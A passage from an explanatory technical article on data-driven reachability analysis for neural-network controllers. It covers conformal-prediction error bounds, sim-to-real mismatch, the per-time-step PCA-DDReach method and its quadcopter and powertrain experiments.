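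The 95 per cent is also an average over possible sets of samples, and a particular set of 60 may contain unusually small errors. If the errors vary continuously, about 5 per cent of such sets give a bound that covers fewer than 90 per cent of new runs, so we should expect this in about three of the 64 regions.

Proving a claim about every initial state needs a bound on the difference between the controllers that holds for every state, like the one Xiang and Shao compute. Computing that bound requires a formula for the images, which distillation was meant to avoid. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that sampling weakens the exhaustive guarantee, and suggest replacing sampling with an exhaustive comparison of the networks in future work.

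An engineer with a camera controller can therefore choose between two incomplete guarantees. A proof that uses a generator can cover every starting state, but only for the generator's images. Conformal prediction can give a result for the real camera, though some runs may fall outside the computed sets. The first version of *Deterministic World Models* combined the two by using conformal prediction to bound the difference between runs with the generator and runs with the real images, and it correctly stated the result for a single random run. A later version leaves this step to future work and claims safety only for the loop with the generator.

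### When the samples don't match real use

The probability also depends on how we draw the starting states. *Bridging Dimensions* draws them uniformly. Suppose the method fails for every starting state in one corner, which makes up 4 per cent of a region, and succeeds everywhere else. It then succeeds on 96 per cent of uniform draws, but on only half of the real vehicle's runs if half of those runs begin in that corner.

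A change in the images has the same effect. For example, errors measured in clear weather don't give a bound for fog. The way engineers collect data can also cause a mismatch. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of data recorded before the controller existed, with commands chosen to explore the system. The states and commands in such data differ from those the controller will produce.

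If the mismatch has a known limit, the bound can allow for it. Let τ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulated and the real error distributions give to any one event. A bound that holds with probability 0.99 in simulation then holds with probability at least 0.99 − τ in reality. To guarantee probability δ in reality from L simulated runs, Hashemi and colleagues use the error with rank

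(L + 1)(1 + 1/L)(δ + τ), rounded up.

With L = 10,000, δ = 0.95 and τ = 0.04, the bound is the 9,902nd smallest error instead of the 9,501st. With 60 samples, the formula gives rank 62, so there is no bound; a bound requires at least 199 samples. No number of samples is enough if δ + τ is 1 or more. The engineer also has to know τ, which is difficult if the real conditions are new.

### One small network per time step

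Hashemi and colleagues' method, *PCA-DDReach*, treats the whole closed loop as unknown and learns its behaviour from recorded runs. The controller's size and the number of pixels it reads therefore don't affect the reachability analysis, although they may make the runs slower to simulate.

An earlier version trained one large network to predict an entire run from its starting state. Hashemi and colleagues instead divide the run into segments, which in their experiments are single time steps, and train a small ReLU network for each. Each network predicts its segment directly from the starting state, so errors don't build up from one network to the next. The networks are small enough to analyse with star sets and can be trained in parallel.

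The method then bounds the prediction errors:

1. For each segment, compute the average error on the training runs and the PCA directions of the errors.
2. Express each error in these directions, measured from the average, and divide each coordinate by its largest absolute value in training.
3. Give each run a single score, the largest of these numbers over all coordinates and time steps.
4. Compute the scores of new runs that played no part in training, and use conformal prediction to bound the score of a future run.
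5. Turn this bound into a box of errors for each segment, and add the box to the reachable set of that segment's network.

Because one score covers the entire run, the probability applies to all time steps together. PCA tightens the error boxes by rotating them, as in generator reduction, but it doesn't reduce the number of states, so a 12-state system still has 12 error directions at every time step, and each network still predicts all 12 states.

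| | Hovering quadcopter | Quadcopter visiting goals | Powertrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 12 | 12 | 27 |
| Time steps analysed | 100 | 4,501 | 4,000 |
| Probability | 99.99% | 99.99% | 95% |
| Allowed mismatch τ | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Runs for training | 42,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs for the error bound | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Networks trained | 100 | 451 | 400 |
| Average training time per network | 39.6 s | 33.7 s | 40.6 s |
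| Average reachability time per network | 1.43 s | 0.03 s | 0.06 s |

In the two longer experiments, Hashemi and colleagues trained a network for every tenth time step and blended neighbouring networks for the steps in between. The guarantee still holds because the error bound comes from runs of the blended networks. On the hovering quadcopter, the sets were tighter than those from the earlier version. The powertrain's set of initial states was too large for exact star sets, so that experiment used approximate ones.

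The powertrain experiment also tests a mismatch between simulation and reality. The "real" system is a second simulation in which the noise has 20 per cent more variance, and τ = 0.04 is an upper limit on the resulting difference. An engineer with a real powertrain wouldn't know this limit. None of the three experiments uses a camera, and all the guarantees apply to a random run.

Using a small network to imitate a larger system works less well when there are many more outputs. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) studies networks that label every pixel of an image. It reports that a small ReLU network may imitate them poorly, which makes the sets valid but loose, and that computing the small network's reachable sets often runs out of memory.

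Two methods from 2026 change how the prediction works. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* learns the distribution of reachable states with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, so it needs no separate model of the dynamics. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* fits a simple model by least squares and propagates zonotopes through it. Its form of conformal prediction accounts for unlucky samples by giving both the probability that the samples produce a good bound and the probability that a good bound covers a new case.
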